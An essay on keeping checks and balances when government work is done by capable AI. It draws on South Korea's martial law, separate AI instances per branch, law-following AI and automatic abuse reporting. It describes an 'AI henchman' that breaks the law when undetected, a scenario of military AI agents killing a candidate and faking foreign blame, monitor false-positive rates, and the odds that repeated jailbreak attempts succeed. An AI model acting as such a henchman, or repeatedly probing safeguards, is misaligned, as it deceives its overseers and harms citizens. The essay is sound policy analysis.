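Most of the men at the top did what Yoon wanted. Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025) reports that the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent hundreds of officers to the Assembly and tried to keep lawmakers out. The Constitutional Court found that he carried out the orders although he clearly knew they were unlawful. But Won reports that he did not cooperate with orders to arrest lawmakers. In February 2026 a trial court sentenced him to 12 years in prison and Yoon to life for insurrection, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. The same court acquitted two other defendants because prosecutors had not proved that they knew and shared the plan's purpose. Yoon has appealed, and the Seoul High Court is due to rule in January 2027.

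Five military commanders were sentenced in September 2026 to between nine and 18 years in prison for their part in sending troops and organising arrest teams (Yonhap's *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026)). Officials also obeyed Yoon before and after the night he declared martial law. In about October 2024 the military flew drones over Pyongyang. Prosecutors said Yoon meant the flights as a provocation that would justify martial law, and an appeal court has cut his sentence for ordering them to 23 years (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)). The people who flew the drones may not have known the purpose, and nobody can refuse an order as illegal without knowing what makes it illegal. Weeks after Yoon's impeachment, presidential guards illegally resisted the investigators who came to arrest him.

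The plan could fail even though the generals obeyed because an operation of this kind needs many people to act, and it can stall at any of them. Suppose it needs 20 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The probability that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it needs only one person, the probability is 90%. These figures are invented, and real soldiers watch each other, so their choices aren't independent. Still, the example shows how a check can work even when nearly everyone complies, and why replacing 19 of the 20 people with machines would remove most of it.

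The evidence about who refused is also less clear than heroic accounts suggest. The defence ministry chose Colonel Cho for a medal, and a special prosecutor decided not to charge him because his response was passive or amounted to refusal. *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that a second team of prosecutors indicted him in August 2026. They allege that he ordered his units to bring batons and move towards the Assembly. His lawyers reply that he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and deliberately kept his troops away. Stalling protects an officer because it is hard to distinguish from slow obedience, and a court must now decide which of the two Cho did.

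South Korean law gave those who refused orders little protection, because it required officials to obey their superiors even when the orders might be unlawful. In November 2025, the government announced plans to abolish that duty, according to *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse* (Hwang, 2025).

### The lawyers around the courts

Some of the firmest objections that night came from military lawyers, who applied the law without waiting for a judge. Their objections illustrate an argument against automating the US federal courts in *Artificial Intelligence, Legal Change, and Separation of Powers* (Michaels, 2020). Hamilton wrote that courts have neither force nor will. Michaels suggests that much of their power to check the other branches may come from the people around them, who have strong reasons to pay attention to the law. For example, because human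 judges decide cases, lawyers study past rulings and advise officials on what a court would accept. If machines decided the cases, fewer people would need to know the law, and fewer would notice when a government broke it.

Michaels also thinks human judges are needed to balance precedent against new circumstances, but a superintelligence might well learn to do that. The argument about the legal community is harder to overcome by building a better machine. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* similarly argues that a system giving the same rulings as a judge would still change the legal system, because judges produce more than rulings.

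Keeping human judges would not fully solve the problem, because the community would still shrink if the servant did the work of law clerks, government lawyers and most advocates. Michaels raises this possibility but does not measure it. Cheap AI legal advice might even lead more citizens to follow what courts decide, though a citizen who asks a chatbot about a ruling has less at stake than an officer whose career depends on getting the law right. Lawyers also don't always speak up. South Korean prosecutors, for example, have charged the defence ministry's legal director with dereliction of duty for failing to advise the minister on the night of the decree.

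### When approval becomes a formality

The usual remedy is to have a person approve the AI's work. This assumes that the person can judge what they are approving. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that nearly all theories of government make the same assumption, that those who govern and those who oversee them have roughly similar minds.

Rost sets six tests for an institution with delegated authority. It should be legitimate, accountable and open to correction. People should be able to contest its power over them, it should stay within its remit, and the rest of government should survive its failure. Central banks do reasonably well on accountability because they publish their reasoning, legislators question them, and politicians can replace their leaders. If the published reasoning is obscure, legislators with their own economists can still see whether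 inflation is on target, so a weakness in one safeguard doesn't have to weaken the others.

Rost then applies the tests to a superintelligence with a limited role in government and finds deep problems with four of the six. Better institutional design might solve two of these, keeping the system within its remit and surviving its failure. The other two, legitimacy and the power to contest its decisions, would need new political theory. Publishing reasons, answering questions and facing sanctions would fail together, because each depends on overseers who can evaluate the system's work. A legal right to override the system is not enough if nobody can use that right well in practice.

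Rost is writing about an AI that holds authority itself, but an official who approves a servant's work needs the same ability. A reviewer might receive 400 decisions on disability benefits a day from a system that is right far more often than the reviewer, each with a persuasive explanation. The reviewer would know that some were wrong but not which. Rejecting a few on a hunch would probably add more errors than it removed, so the sensible policy would be to approve everything. Better training or a sterner warning would not change this. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on warnings in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it let judges use a secret risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not decide the sentence. Rost notes that this distinction between advice and decision lasts only while judges can form their own view.

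Rost gives no data on how often reviewers become rubber stamps, and the argument fits some cases better than others. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even if it were fully visible. In a third case, which matters more for South Korea, a person could recognise that an act is wrong without following the reasoning behind it. A soldier does not need to understand how a superintelligence planned a raid to know that dragging legislators out of their chamber is wrong.

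That soldier does need to know where the raid is. Colonel Cho's lawyers say he thought he was dealing with a drill, and a superintelligence that wrote every briefing could describe the Assembly as a building that terrorists had seized. Someone approving the raid from an office would have only that description, whereas a soldier at the door would see the lawmakers. The approver's rank also matters, because a rule that a senior commander must authorise every use of force would have put the decision with the generals who complied.

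### What the friction costs

People who can obstruct bad orders can also obstruct good ones. If each of those 20 people also had a 2% chance of refusing a lawful order they disliked or misunderstood, about a third of lawful orders would stall. A president who won an election on a promise to speed up building permits could fairly complain about officials who delayed the applications, since those officials, like Colonel Kim, were not elected. Won admires the officers who resisted but accepts that it is usually not desirable for junior officials to question their orders.

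A partial reply is to protect only the refusal of unlawful orders, as bills in South Korea propose, though officials who dislike a lawful policy would still find ways to delay it. Legislatures could also replace some accidental delay with deliberate delay. For instance, a statute could make an agency wait 30 days before it cuts off benefits on a new legal theory, but let it process ordinary claims immediately. Courts would have time to act, and applicants would not have to wait for a human clerk.

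Foreign competition is a more serious objection. An army that waits for human soldiers may lose to one that doesn't, and Forethought's report predicts that this pressure will drive military automation. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* concedes that safeguards may slow adoption, and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives its foreign rivals. It therefore favours safeguards that reduce capability only slightly.

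### Keeping people only where the state uses force

One compromise is to automate the paperwork but keep people wherever the government arrests, raids or shoots. People are more likely to recognise a wrong there, and mistakes are harder to reverse. Competition with foreign rivals may require missile defence that reacts faster than a human can, but it gives a government little reason to automate force at home, where operations such as entering a parliament don't need that speed.

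Machines that a country buys to fight abroad could still be used at home. To limit this risk, Forethought proposes geofencing, which is software that stops a weapon from working in certain places, and requiring several people to authorise the weapon's use. It also proposes capping how much autonomous force any one person can command, so that nobody controls enough to stage a coup. In South Korea, a related rule will require soldiers and police to get the speaker's consent before entering the parliamentary compound, even under martial law (Michigan Public, 2025). A geofence that only the speaker could unlock would apply the same rule to machines, provided the president could not order someone to rewrite the software.

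Even if all of this worked, it would protect people mainly against coups. A government can ruin someone without touching them, by freezing a bank account, stopping a salary or cancelling a licence. None of these requires a soldier, even when an agency breaks the law by freezing accounts for ninety days instead of the permitted thirty. Keeping a human at every such step would bring back rubber-stamping and delays.

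For this kind of work, the proposals try to build the lost checks into the AI systems themselves. Forethought suggests logging all government use of AI and automatically flagging suspicious behaviour to oversight bodies. It argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they leave records of what they do and often of their reasoning. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could automatically report abuses to Congress or comply with court orders. Automatic reports might partly replace leaks, though an employee can leak something they judge scandalous even if no rule covers it. The logs would also be far too long for legislators and their staff to read, so Congress would need its own AI system to search them.

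## The case for a separate instance under each branch

If Congress borrowed the executive's AI system to search the executive's logs, it would be like relying on an agency's staff to inspect their own agency. Separate command would avoid this by giving each branch its own instance.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give the broadest argument for rival systems. The three Google researchers reject the idea that AI will end up as one enormous mind, because they think intelligence has always come from groups. They point out that some AI models, trained only to reach correct answers, began to debate different points of view in their reasoning, which made them more accurate. They want governments to have AI systems with distinct values, such as transparency or due process, to check the systems used by companies and by other branches.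 For example, a judicial AI could examine whether an executive AI's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Without such systems, they say, financial regulators will be relying on business graduates with spreadsheets to police traders whose AI systems collude.

The essay is only a few pages long and reports no test of one government system checking another. Also, a model argues with itself to get the right answer, whereas an agency under investigation may be trying to win.

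Evans and colleagues' proposal goes further than separate command. An AI that valued due process would object to an unfair risk score even if no judge had asked, while an obedient instance would look only if a judge told it to. Separate command therefore still depends on ambitious officials for the motive to intervene, as Madison's design did. An AI with built-in values could supply that motive when officials lack it, but somebody would have to choose the values, and a system that pursued them against the judges' wishes would no longer simply serve the judges.

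Evans and colleagues compare their institutions to a courtroom, which they say works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. By that reasoning, copies of one model could fill every role. But courts do not normally let two lawyers from the same firm represent opposing sides, however well each knows the role, because the two share files, a boss and an income. Instances of one AI system could share much more.

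### How separate the instances would have to be

The case of the agency that freezes bank accounts for ninety days instead of thirty shows what each degree of separation would add.

The weakest kind of separation is to give each instance separate instructions. The committee that wrote the statute and the agency that breaks it use the same model on the same computers, but the committee's instance is instructed to serve the committee. This mainly restores the motive to investigate. When the chair is annoyed with the agency, the committee's instance will look for accounts frozen too long instead of writing a summary that suits everybody.

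If each branch's instance had its own memory and logs, the agency could not find out what the chair had been asking and prepare its excuses before the hearing. Leaders of two branches would also find it harder to arrange a corrupt deal through a common go-between. But Congress's separate instance would start without the agency's records, which a shared instance already holds, so Congress could end up knowing less than before. The design therefore needs to give each overseer a legal right to read the records of whoever it oversees. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, a self-published book by a programmer, would let Congress see every input, output and step of reasoning of the executive's AI.

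Separate hardware protects Congress from interference. If Congress's instance ran in a data centre managed by the executive, officials there could slow it down during an investigation or copy its memory. Having its own computers would protect what Congress knows and the powers it can use alone, such as calling witnesses and drafting a budget cut.

Separately trained models help the branches catch errors that access to records alone would not reveal. If the agency and the committee use the same model and it misreads the thirty-day rule, the agency's instance will apply the misreading and the committee's instance may well approve it, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. A model with different training has a better chance of noticing the error.

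Separate suppliers guard against a company that puts the same flaw or favouritism into everything it sells. Forethought recommends several suppliers for military AI but adds that this achieves little if they all build on one developer's models. Even companies with separate models might not be independent of the executive. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that firms whose fortunes depend on a regulator learn to anticipate its preferences without explicit pressure. The executive has far more work for AI than Congress or the courts do, so each branch's supplier could end up trying to please the executive.

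The American branches are still near the weak end of this scale because they are adopting the same few products. Moving all the way to the strong end would help a lot with motive and knowledge but much less with means, because no arrangement of models and data centres changes who commands the police.

### What each instance would do all day

Suppose the branches have chosen strong separation. The executive's instance watches transactions, freezes suspicious accounts and answers complaints. It has frozen 1,200 accounts for ninety days because the agency's lawyers decided that the statute allows two renewals of thirty days each. It reports this to the head of the agency, who is satisfied.

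Congress's instance reads the executive's logs overnight and finds the 1,200 accounts. It also finds in the committee's papers that members considered and rejected a ninety-day limit. It then drafts hearing questions and a clause that would rule out renewals, and the chair decides whether to use them.

In a short story within the book, Fisher describes a stricter version for secret work. A sealed AI system under Congress's control reviews every request the president makes to the executive's AI. Legislators see nothing unless the system flags a request as unusual, and then only a small subcommittee of senators sees it. The president asks for an investigation of a defeated election rival as a suspected terrorist. The system flags this as unusual but not illegal, and the subcommittee gives the system an oversight budget of ten billion tokens (the small units of text that AI models process),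 worth about $10,000. If the executive spends more on its investigation, Congress's system will recommend spending more on oversight.

Such a system would fix a weakness in how inspectors general check the executive. Congress created these officials in 1978 to report wrongdoing inside agencies, but Fisher notes that it left their selection and management to the executive because it had no way to hire and supervise them itself. Automated inspectors would need much less supervision, and both Congress and the executive could vet them.

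The courts' instance starts work when somebody with a frozen account sues. It checks the citations in both sides' arguments, reads the agency's full record and tells the judge which facts the renewal theory depends on. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that judges have mostly had to check an agency's procedure because they could not follow its substance. Justice John Paul Stevens said as much when the Supreme Court discussed a technical pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Procedure then piles up, as in Caputo's example of a recent air-quality standard that changed one number. Officials took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. With AI, courts and legislators could test the assumptions and evidence directly instead of confirming that a paper trail exists.

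A judge who relied on such an instance could still become a rubber stamp, like the reviewer of benefit decisions. But that reviewer sees only one explanation, whereas under separate command the judge would see the agency's argument and a reply from a system ordered to find faults in it. People often recognise an error they could not have found themselves. This helps only if the second system finds the error, which is why supporters care about separate weights.

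### Experts who answer to the legislature

Legislatures have long hired their own experts, with mixed results. In 1921, Congress moved the auditing of federal spending from the Treasury to what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves for fifteen years. GAO has plenty of skill but sometimes lacks access to information. In 2002 it sued to learn whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met with, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

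The Congressional Budget Office shows what a branch gains when its experts do have the numbers. Congress created it in 1974, during a dispute with President Richard Nixon over money he refused to spend, so that legislators would not have to rely on White House estimates. In 1994, the office calculated that President Bill Clinton's health plan would add about $74 billion to deficits over six years, although the White House had said it would reduce them. Clinton's party controlled both chambers and had chosen the office's director. Legislators loyal to the president might never have sought that figure, but they could hardly ignore it once their own experts had published it.

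The Office of Technology Assessment is the closest precedent for a congressional AI staff and the least encouraging, because Congress closed it without any interference from a president. A 1972 law created it to explain new technology to Congress, with a board split evenly between the parties. Republicans won Congress in 1994 and stopped the office's funding the next year. They wanted to cut Congress's own budget before anyone else's, and the office, which cost roughly $20 million a year, had few defenders. Critics said its reports came too late and duplicated other work, and some conservatives resented its doubts about President Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme.

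Britain has more need of independent parliamentary staff, because the government normally controls the majority in the House of Commons. The clerks, librarians and researchers there work for the House, not the civil service, under a commission of MPs that the Speaker chairs. An opposition MP can get a briefing on a minister's bill from the Commons Library, and the minister has no say over who writes it.

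Congress's position on AI is weaker. According to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, Congress often relies on industry lobbyists, the executive and a small group of nominally independent specialists for expertise. The Hill's *A year after Loper Bright, Congress has failed to step up* (2025) describes legislators proposing deep cuts to their own support bodies just after the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what laws mean. Expert agencies inside the executive are also less useful to Congress than they were because, as Caputo recounts, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in June 2026, ending Congress's power to protect the heads of such agencies from dismissal by the president. Congress now has to employ its own experts if it wants ones the president cannot fire.

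In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes a Congressional AI Research Office as part of a plan for Congress to approve the executive's riskiest AI systems before use. The office would have permanent technical experts, staff with security clearances, and secure computers on which members could test prototypes. It would also judge whether the executive's own test results were credible. Most of the staff would be split between the majority and minority parties, with some shared experts for less partisan work. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have strong protections.

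If each party had its own staff in the office, both might have a reason to keep it open, which OTA lacked. But a finding from one party's experts is easier to dismiss, and people took the 1994 budget figure seriously because it came from neither side. If each party had its own instance, the legislature might get conflicting sets of facts.

O'Keefe doubts that the office alone would wake Congress "from its current slumber". Rozenshtein would revive OTA and give judges access to court-appointed AI experts, but he also concedes that expertise does not guarantee political will. He borrows law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for AI systems that are both hard to understand and kept secret. Better experts can make these systems easier to understand, but the executive still controls access to them.

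### An experiment with separated AI agents

No state has tried separate command, but engineers have begun to design separated powers for groups of AI agents. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a design for agents that belong to different owners and draw on a shared pool of resources. The agents propose rules and vote on them. The winning rules become smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read. Ordinary software carries out the contracts, and a human panel settles disputes and punishes the owners of agents that misbehave. Ruan and Zhang chose this division because people cannot reliably see how an agent reasons but can read the rule it helped to make.

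A proposal needs at least five sponsors and a vote with 60% turnout among the agents, and software rejects it if it conflicts with a constitution that humans wrote. Each branch also gets different information. The agents that make rules see how well the work is going but not the inner workings of the agents doing it. The agents doing the work see the contract but not the debate behind it. The human panel sees the voting record and the audit trail but cannot order either branch to make a rule or do a job.

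Ruan and Zhang had completed only pilot runs, with five agents and mock contracts, when they published the design in April 2026. The pilots showed that the experiment was feasible. The full version calls for 40 runs with 200 agents each. Halfway through each run, the researchers will remove 20 of the most reputable agents and add 15 hostile ones, five of which vote as a bloc. They predict that agents under the complete system will finish more than 80% of their projects and agents without any rules fewer than 40%.

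Good results would still be weak evidence about governments. In AgentCity, work and payment go through the contracts, so the system can freeze an agent that breaks the rules or take its owner's deposit. A general who ignores a statute can't be stopped in these ways. Ruan and Zhang also accept that the design has no defence if the human panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile, so at least one branch has to be honest.

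More important here, Ruan and Zhang also assume that AgentCity's four "clerk" agents are trustworthy. The clerks serve everyone, registering the participants, running the debates, inspecting the process and turning approved proposals into code. AgentCity therefore separates the powers but keeps a common staff. Ruan and Zhang leave the study of corrupt clerks to future work, so the planned experiment will not show what happens when that staff is at fault.

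### Who gives the orders for Congress

The executive's instance can take its orders from the president, but Congress has 535 voting members in two chambers, and they often want opposite things. O'Keefe and colleagues repeat the old remark that Congress is "a 'they' not an 'it'", and expect the executive to gain more from AI partly because it can act as one. An instance that obeys Congress is no help when Congress cannot agree on what it wants.

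The economist Tyler Cowen listed the practical difficulties, without resolving them, in *AGI and the division of powers within government* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). Suppose that a very capable system is too expensive or too dangerous to offer to everyone. If any member of the House can consult it, incumbents may gain a large advantage over their challengers, and a reckless member could pass the answers to a foreign power. Cowen also asks whether the president can veto other people's access, and whether a party that wins the presidency and both chambers gets a monopoly. In Britain, somebody would have to define "the party in opposition", and people might found a small party just to gain access.

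Letting the leaders of each chamber command the instance would be simple, but leaders from the president's party could tell it not to examine the president's conduct. Forethought would give trusted legislators from more than one party the same access as the head of state or, where a capability is too dangerous to share, at least the ability to monitor how others use it. Fisher's sealed reviewer would keep more information secret, but someone would still have to define "unusual", and a majority from the president's party could write a definition that excludes the president's conduct.

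Part of the problem comes from treating requests for information like decisions. Congress decides by voting, so its instance should not cut an agency's budget because one senator says so. But research doesn't require a majority, so any sizeable group of members could have the right to order a search of the executive's logs and see the results. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can similarly force it to set up an investigating committee. Such a right would preserve Madison's knowledge condition even when one party controls everything, though an investigation that the majority disliked would probably lead to publicity rather than legislation.

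The problem is easier in the courts, because judges already decide cases alone or in small panels. A trial judge's instance should answer to that judge, not to the appeals court that may reverse the ruling.

### Deadlock, computing power and force

Giving each branch its own capable instance could also make conflict too easy. A committee with a dozen human employees can write only so many demands for documents. Its instance could write ten thousand in a morning, the agency's instance could answer each one with a reasoned refusal, and the courts' instance would have to handle all the resulting disputes. Supporters can reply that reading logs delays nobody. Deadlock arises where one branch needs another's consent, and the constitution and statutes determine how often that happens. Capable instances might even reduce deadlock. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could help Congress negotiate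 and draft a bipartisan law quickly when an abuse comes to light.

Competition between the branches for computing power is harder to avoid, because AI systems usually do better work with more of it. Fisher wants a law that gives Congress as much computing power as the executive has. Forethought warns that wide access to a model may not be enough if a few people control most of the computing power needed to get the best results from it. The executive may also get new models first. Forethought reports that under a recent executive order, some parts of the US government will have privileged access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

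How many decisions Congress's instance must examine depends on the abuse it is looking for. Suppose the executive's instance makes a million decisions a year and 1% of them are illegal. If Congress's instance examines 500 at random, or one in every two thousand, it has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one illegal decision. Now suppose that only ten decisions are illegal, all aimed at the president's opponents. The same sample would have about a 0.5% chance of including any of them. Congress's instance would have to search everything, and the executive might put great effort into making those ten look ordinary. An obedient instance would help if told to, since obedience stops it from deceiving its own principals but not those of another branch.

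Equal computing budgets would help with the harder search, particularly because the executive also has to use its share for governing. But a law guaranteeing them is another of Madison's parchment barriers if Congress can waive it in an emergency. Fisher's story shows how it could fail. North Korea launches a cyberattack, and Congress lets the executive use more of the available computing power for defence. The president chooses that moment to ask Congress to approve a new AI model that will secretly accept unconstitutional orders. Citizens discover the trick using their own computing budgets.

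Even with all the computing power it wanted, Congress would not command the soldiers, the police or the payment systems. Its instance could prove overnight that 1,200 accounts were frozen illegally but could not unfreeze any of them. Fisher would give Congress a fast way to suspend payments for the executive's AI, because such systems work so quickly that a month's delay could allow years' worth of damage. Current law makes that difficult. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change the executive's legal powers only by passing a bill in both chambers and sending it to the president, who can veto it.

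Congress could get around the veto by funding the executive's AI a few months at a time, so the money would run out unless both chambers renewed it. The Constitution similarly bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. But a lapse would also stop the systems that pay pensions and track storms, so Congress would hesitate to allow one. A president whose AI ran on computers the government already owned might also keep using it after the funding ended.

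Giving the other branches their own armed machines would create a different danger. Forethought warns that a committee such as a court could stage a coup with AI systems that deferred to it completely. Soldiers today would be unlikely to support a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the other two branches, but machines built to obey the court would support it.

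## The case for one servant bound by shared rules

Under shared rules, one servant would work for Congress, the president and the courts, and the constitution would determine which orders it took from each. No court or president would have machines that obeyed them completely. For example, a judge could have a bank account unfrozen but could not cut an agency's budget, and the president could direct the police but could not tell them to ignore a court's judgment.

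A shared servant could also carry out valid orders directly, which servants under separate command mostly could not. Because it would run the payment system, a valid order to release illegally frozen accounts would take effect at once.

### Loyalty within the law

The design builds on law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues set out in *Law-Following AI* (2025). A law-following agent works loyally for its principal but refuses to break the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever that benefits its principal. A henchman may obey most laws most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but only to keep its principal out of trouble. It stops obeying when the risk of discovery is low enough.

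In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president in a close election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. Law-following agents would have refused, but these agents hack the candidate's self-driving bus, steer it off a bridge and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers.

The scholars base their argument on how the law treats human agents, such as employees and brokers. An agent must generally follow the principal's lawful instructions. Courts will not enforce a contract to do something illegal, and an agent who breaks the law is liable even if the principal ordered it. These rules work partly because human agents fear punishment. AI agents don't, so the scholars want developers to build them to refuse illegal orders, and want the government to test for this before deploying them.

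They doubt that suing the government afterwards would be enough. Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner loses his sight. He can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue. The federal statute that allows such suits covers only a "person", the state itself may be immune, and the medical staff believed the note.

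The scholars would therefore make AI agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to an existing parallel in Spanish investment funds, which people can sue and regulators can fine even though the funds are not legal persons.

### Why the law and not the developer's values

Developers already train AI models to refuse some requests on ethical grounds, and this has angered some people. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and many critics concluded that the company had built its politics into the product. The four scholars think the law is a more legitimate constraint than ethics in a society that disagrees about values. People largely agree on which texts count as law, and in a republic elected representatives have approved much of it. Courts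 can also settle disputes about what the law means, while no comparable body can settle disputes about ethics.

The argument for shared rules is stronger for a servant of the whole government than for a chatbot. If the servant could refuse lawful orders that offended its developer's values, an unelected company would have a veto over all three branches. A servant that refuses only illegal orders applies limits that the constitution and the branches have set.

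The scholars do not want AI agents to obey every law perfectly. They care much more about the constitution, criminal law and basic rules on injuring others than about jaywalking. They would also let an agent take some legal risks, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. They leave open which laws agents should have to obey.

### One agent with several principals

*Law-Following AI* assumes for simplicity that each agent has one human principal, but a servant of the whole government would have at least three. "Common Agency" (1986), by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, presents a mathematical model in which several principals separately try to influence one agent. In the model, the principals together pay no more than they must for whatever the agent does, but its action is often not the one they would have chosen if they had cooperated.

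An example with invented figures shows how an agent can gain from having two principals. An agency can enforce a pollution rule strictly or leniently and does not care which. A congressional committee would offer the agency up to 30 in budget, staff, promotions or other benefits for strict enforcement, and the White House would offer up to 40 for lenient enforcement. If the White House were the only principal, it could get leniency by offering almost nothing. Because the committee is willing to offer 30, the White House has to offer slightly more. The agency is lenient either way, but it gains about 30 when the two principals compete.

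Overseers can also leave the work to each other, a problem Sean Gailmard examined in "Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making" (2009). Each overseer benefits if somebody investigates the agency but would rather another did it, so the agency may get less scrutiny than any of them wants.

A servant with no aims of its own would avoid the first problem and might reduce the second. It would not seek a budget or a promotion, so it would gain nothing by playing its principals off against each other. If it kept a log as it worked, investigations would take less effort, and overseers would have less reason to wait for someone else to start one.

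But the bidding did determine whose wishes the agency followed, and a servant that cannot be bought needs another way to choose whom to obey. If its builders made it obey the latest order, a judge could order it to release an account and the agency could order it to freeze the account again a second later. The branch that gave orders fastest, the executive, would usually win. Obeying the first order instead would reward whoever acted before the others knew. The servant therefore needs a ranking of orders, and it has no preferences on which to base one.

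### How the servant would handle an order

The constitution supplies much of the ranking. The servant could apply it to each order in four steps.

1. **Identify the principal.** The servant establishes who is giving the order and in what capacity. One senator is not the Senate, and a judge has authority only over cases before the court.
2. **Check the branch's powers.** Congress can change the limit on freezing accounts by passing a law, but it cannot order the servant to punish a named person. The president can direct how an agency carries out a law but cannot spend money that Congress has not granted.
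3. **Check the order against existing law.** An order of a kind that the branch may give can still contradict the constitution, a statute or a court judgment.
4. **Act, refuse or refer.** The servant carries out an order that passes and refuses one that clearly fails. It refers a doubtful order to a human authority, usually a court, and meanwhile takes only steps that it can undo.

In the case of the frozen accounts, the procedure might work as follows.

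| Order | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agency freezes a suspect's account for thirty days | Act | The statute allows it |
| The agency renews the freeze twice, to ninety days | Refer | The agency's lawyers have an arguable theory that no court has tested |
| One senator orders the account's release | Refuse | A single member of Congress cannot direct an agency |
| A committee asks how many accounts are frozen | Act | Congress may investigate how agencies carry out its laws |
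| A judge orders the release of the account of someone who sued | Act | The court has authority over the case |

The ninety-day freeze is the hard case because the servant must judge how doubtful the agency's theory is. *Law-Following AI* considers having an agent predict what a court would decide, which would tie the agent's judgment to a human authority. Federal judges already make similar predictions when they have to apply state law that the state's courts have not settled.

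The prediction would have to exclude improper ways of winning, so that an agent does not conclude that an act is legal because it could hide the evidence, bribe the judge or persuade the president to pardon it. The method fails for rules that bind the executive but are unlikely to reach a court, since there may be no rulings to base a prediction on.

### Automatic compliance and automatic reports

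An AI bound by shared rules would automatically comply with court orders, because a valid judgment passes every check. Courts would then no longer need the executive's cooperation. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of automatic compliance in their agenda on executive-branch AI.

Instant compliance also carries a risk. If a judge releases a suspect's money and the suspect sends it abroad, a successful appeal comes too late. The rules would need to allow a short pause for appeals, except in cases where waiting would do serious harm, such as the prisoner's missing medicine.

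A mistaken ruling could also spread quickly. The four scholars imagine a single trial judge whose reading of the law changes the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. They suggest giving such disputes to a panel of trial judges drawn at random from around the country. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask about having the AI comply automatically with congressional subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) and send live updates to chosen committees. Presidents often resist subpoenas by claiming that documents are confidential, and then bargain with Congress. An AI that complied automatically would need a rule about which documents Congress may see, but both branches have often preferred to bargain. A separate AI system that audits the executive's work without revealing secrets might get around this problem.

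Automatic reports of abuse could easily overwhelm Congress. Suppose the servant takes ten million actions a year, of which 100 are abuses. Its monitor catches 90% of the abuses and wrongly flags one lawful action in a thousand. Congress would receive 90 genuine reports and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred would be real. Staff might soon stop reading them. A monitor that required stronger evidence before flagging an action would send fewer false reports but miss more abuses.

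A simpler rule, reporting to Congress every order that the servant refuses as illegal, might achieve more. Without it, an official whose order is refused can reword it and try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to get past the safeguards of 24 models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant. At 0.3%, if every attempt were independent, someone who tried 500 times would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰). An official who knew that Congress would read about each refusal would be much less likely to try that many times.

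### AI that maintains a balance of power

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, would design the whole system partly to provide this kind of resistance. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, he proposed that governments hand their work to AI systems built to "maintain a balance of power". The systems would follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, so that no single official could suppress the report. Davidson hopes they will be in place before AI progress becomes too fast for human checks, and thinks they might resist misuse better than people do because they are harder to intimidate.

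The interviewer objected that if the government sets the rules, it could use them to stage a coup. Davidson answered that setting limits is different from making a system loyal to someone. For example, a rule against using the servant to keep legislators from voting blocks one route to a coup without helping anyone stage one, whereas a rule that the servant must obey the head of state in effect gives that person an army. Shared rules would be safer if they were mainly limits that applied to everybody.

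In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson conceded that even limits of this kind could lock in too much. The host, Daniel Filan, noted that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. He also joked that he was only 90% sure the US Air Force is constitutional, since the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy. Davidson accepted that anyone who automates an army is deciding in advance what it will do in a constitutional crisis. For example, they would have to decide which side the machines would back if California tried to secede illegally but with wide public support, a choice nobody has to make beforehand with human soldiers.

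Davidson suggested that AI systems could follow the decision they predict the Supreme Court would make if its members were acting in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, a Court that wanted to seize power could rule in its own favour. But a servant following this rule would have to judge whether the justices were acting in good faith, which would give it a great deal of authority over them.

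Waiting for guidance is not always safe either. Davidson noted that a coup could succeed with only a tenth of an army's AI systems if the other nine-tenths did nothing during the confusion. Inaction could also help human plotters. If a few hundred armed people occupied the Capitol and claimed to be acting legally, a servant that referred the question to a court would leave them in control until the court answered. The rules would need to authorise some defensive actions in advance.

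### How well current models keep rules

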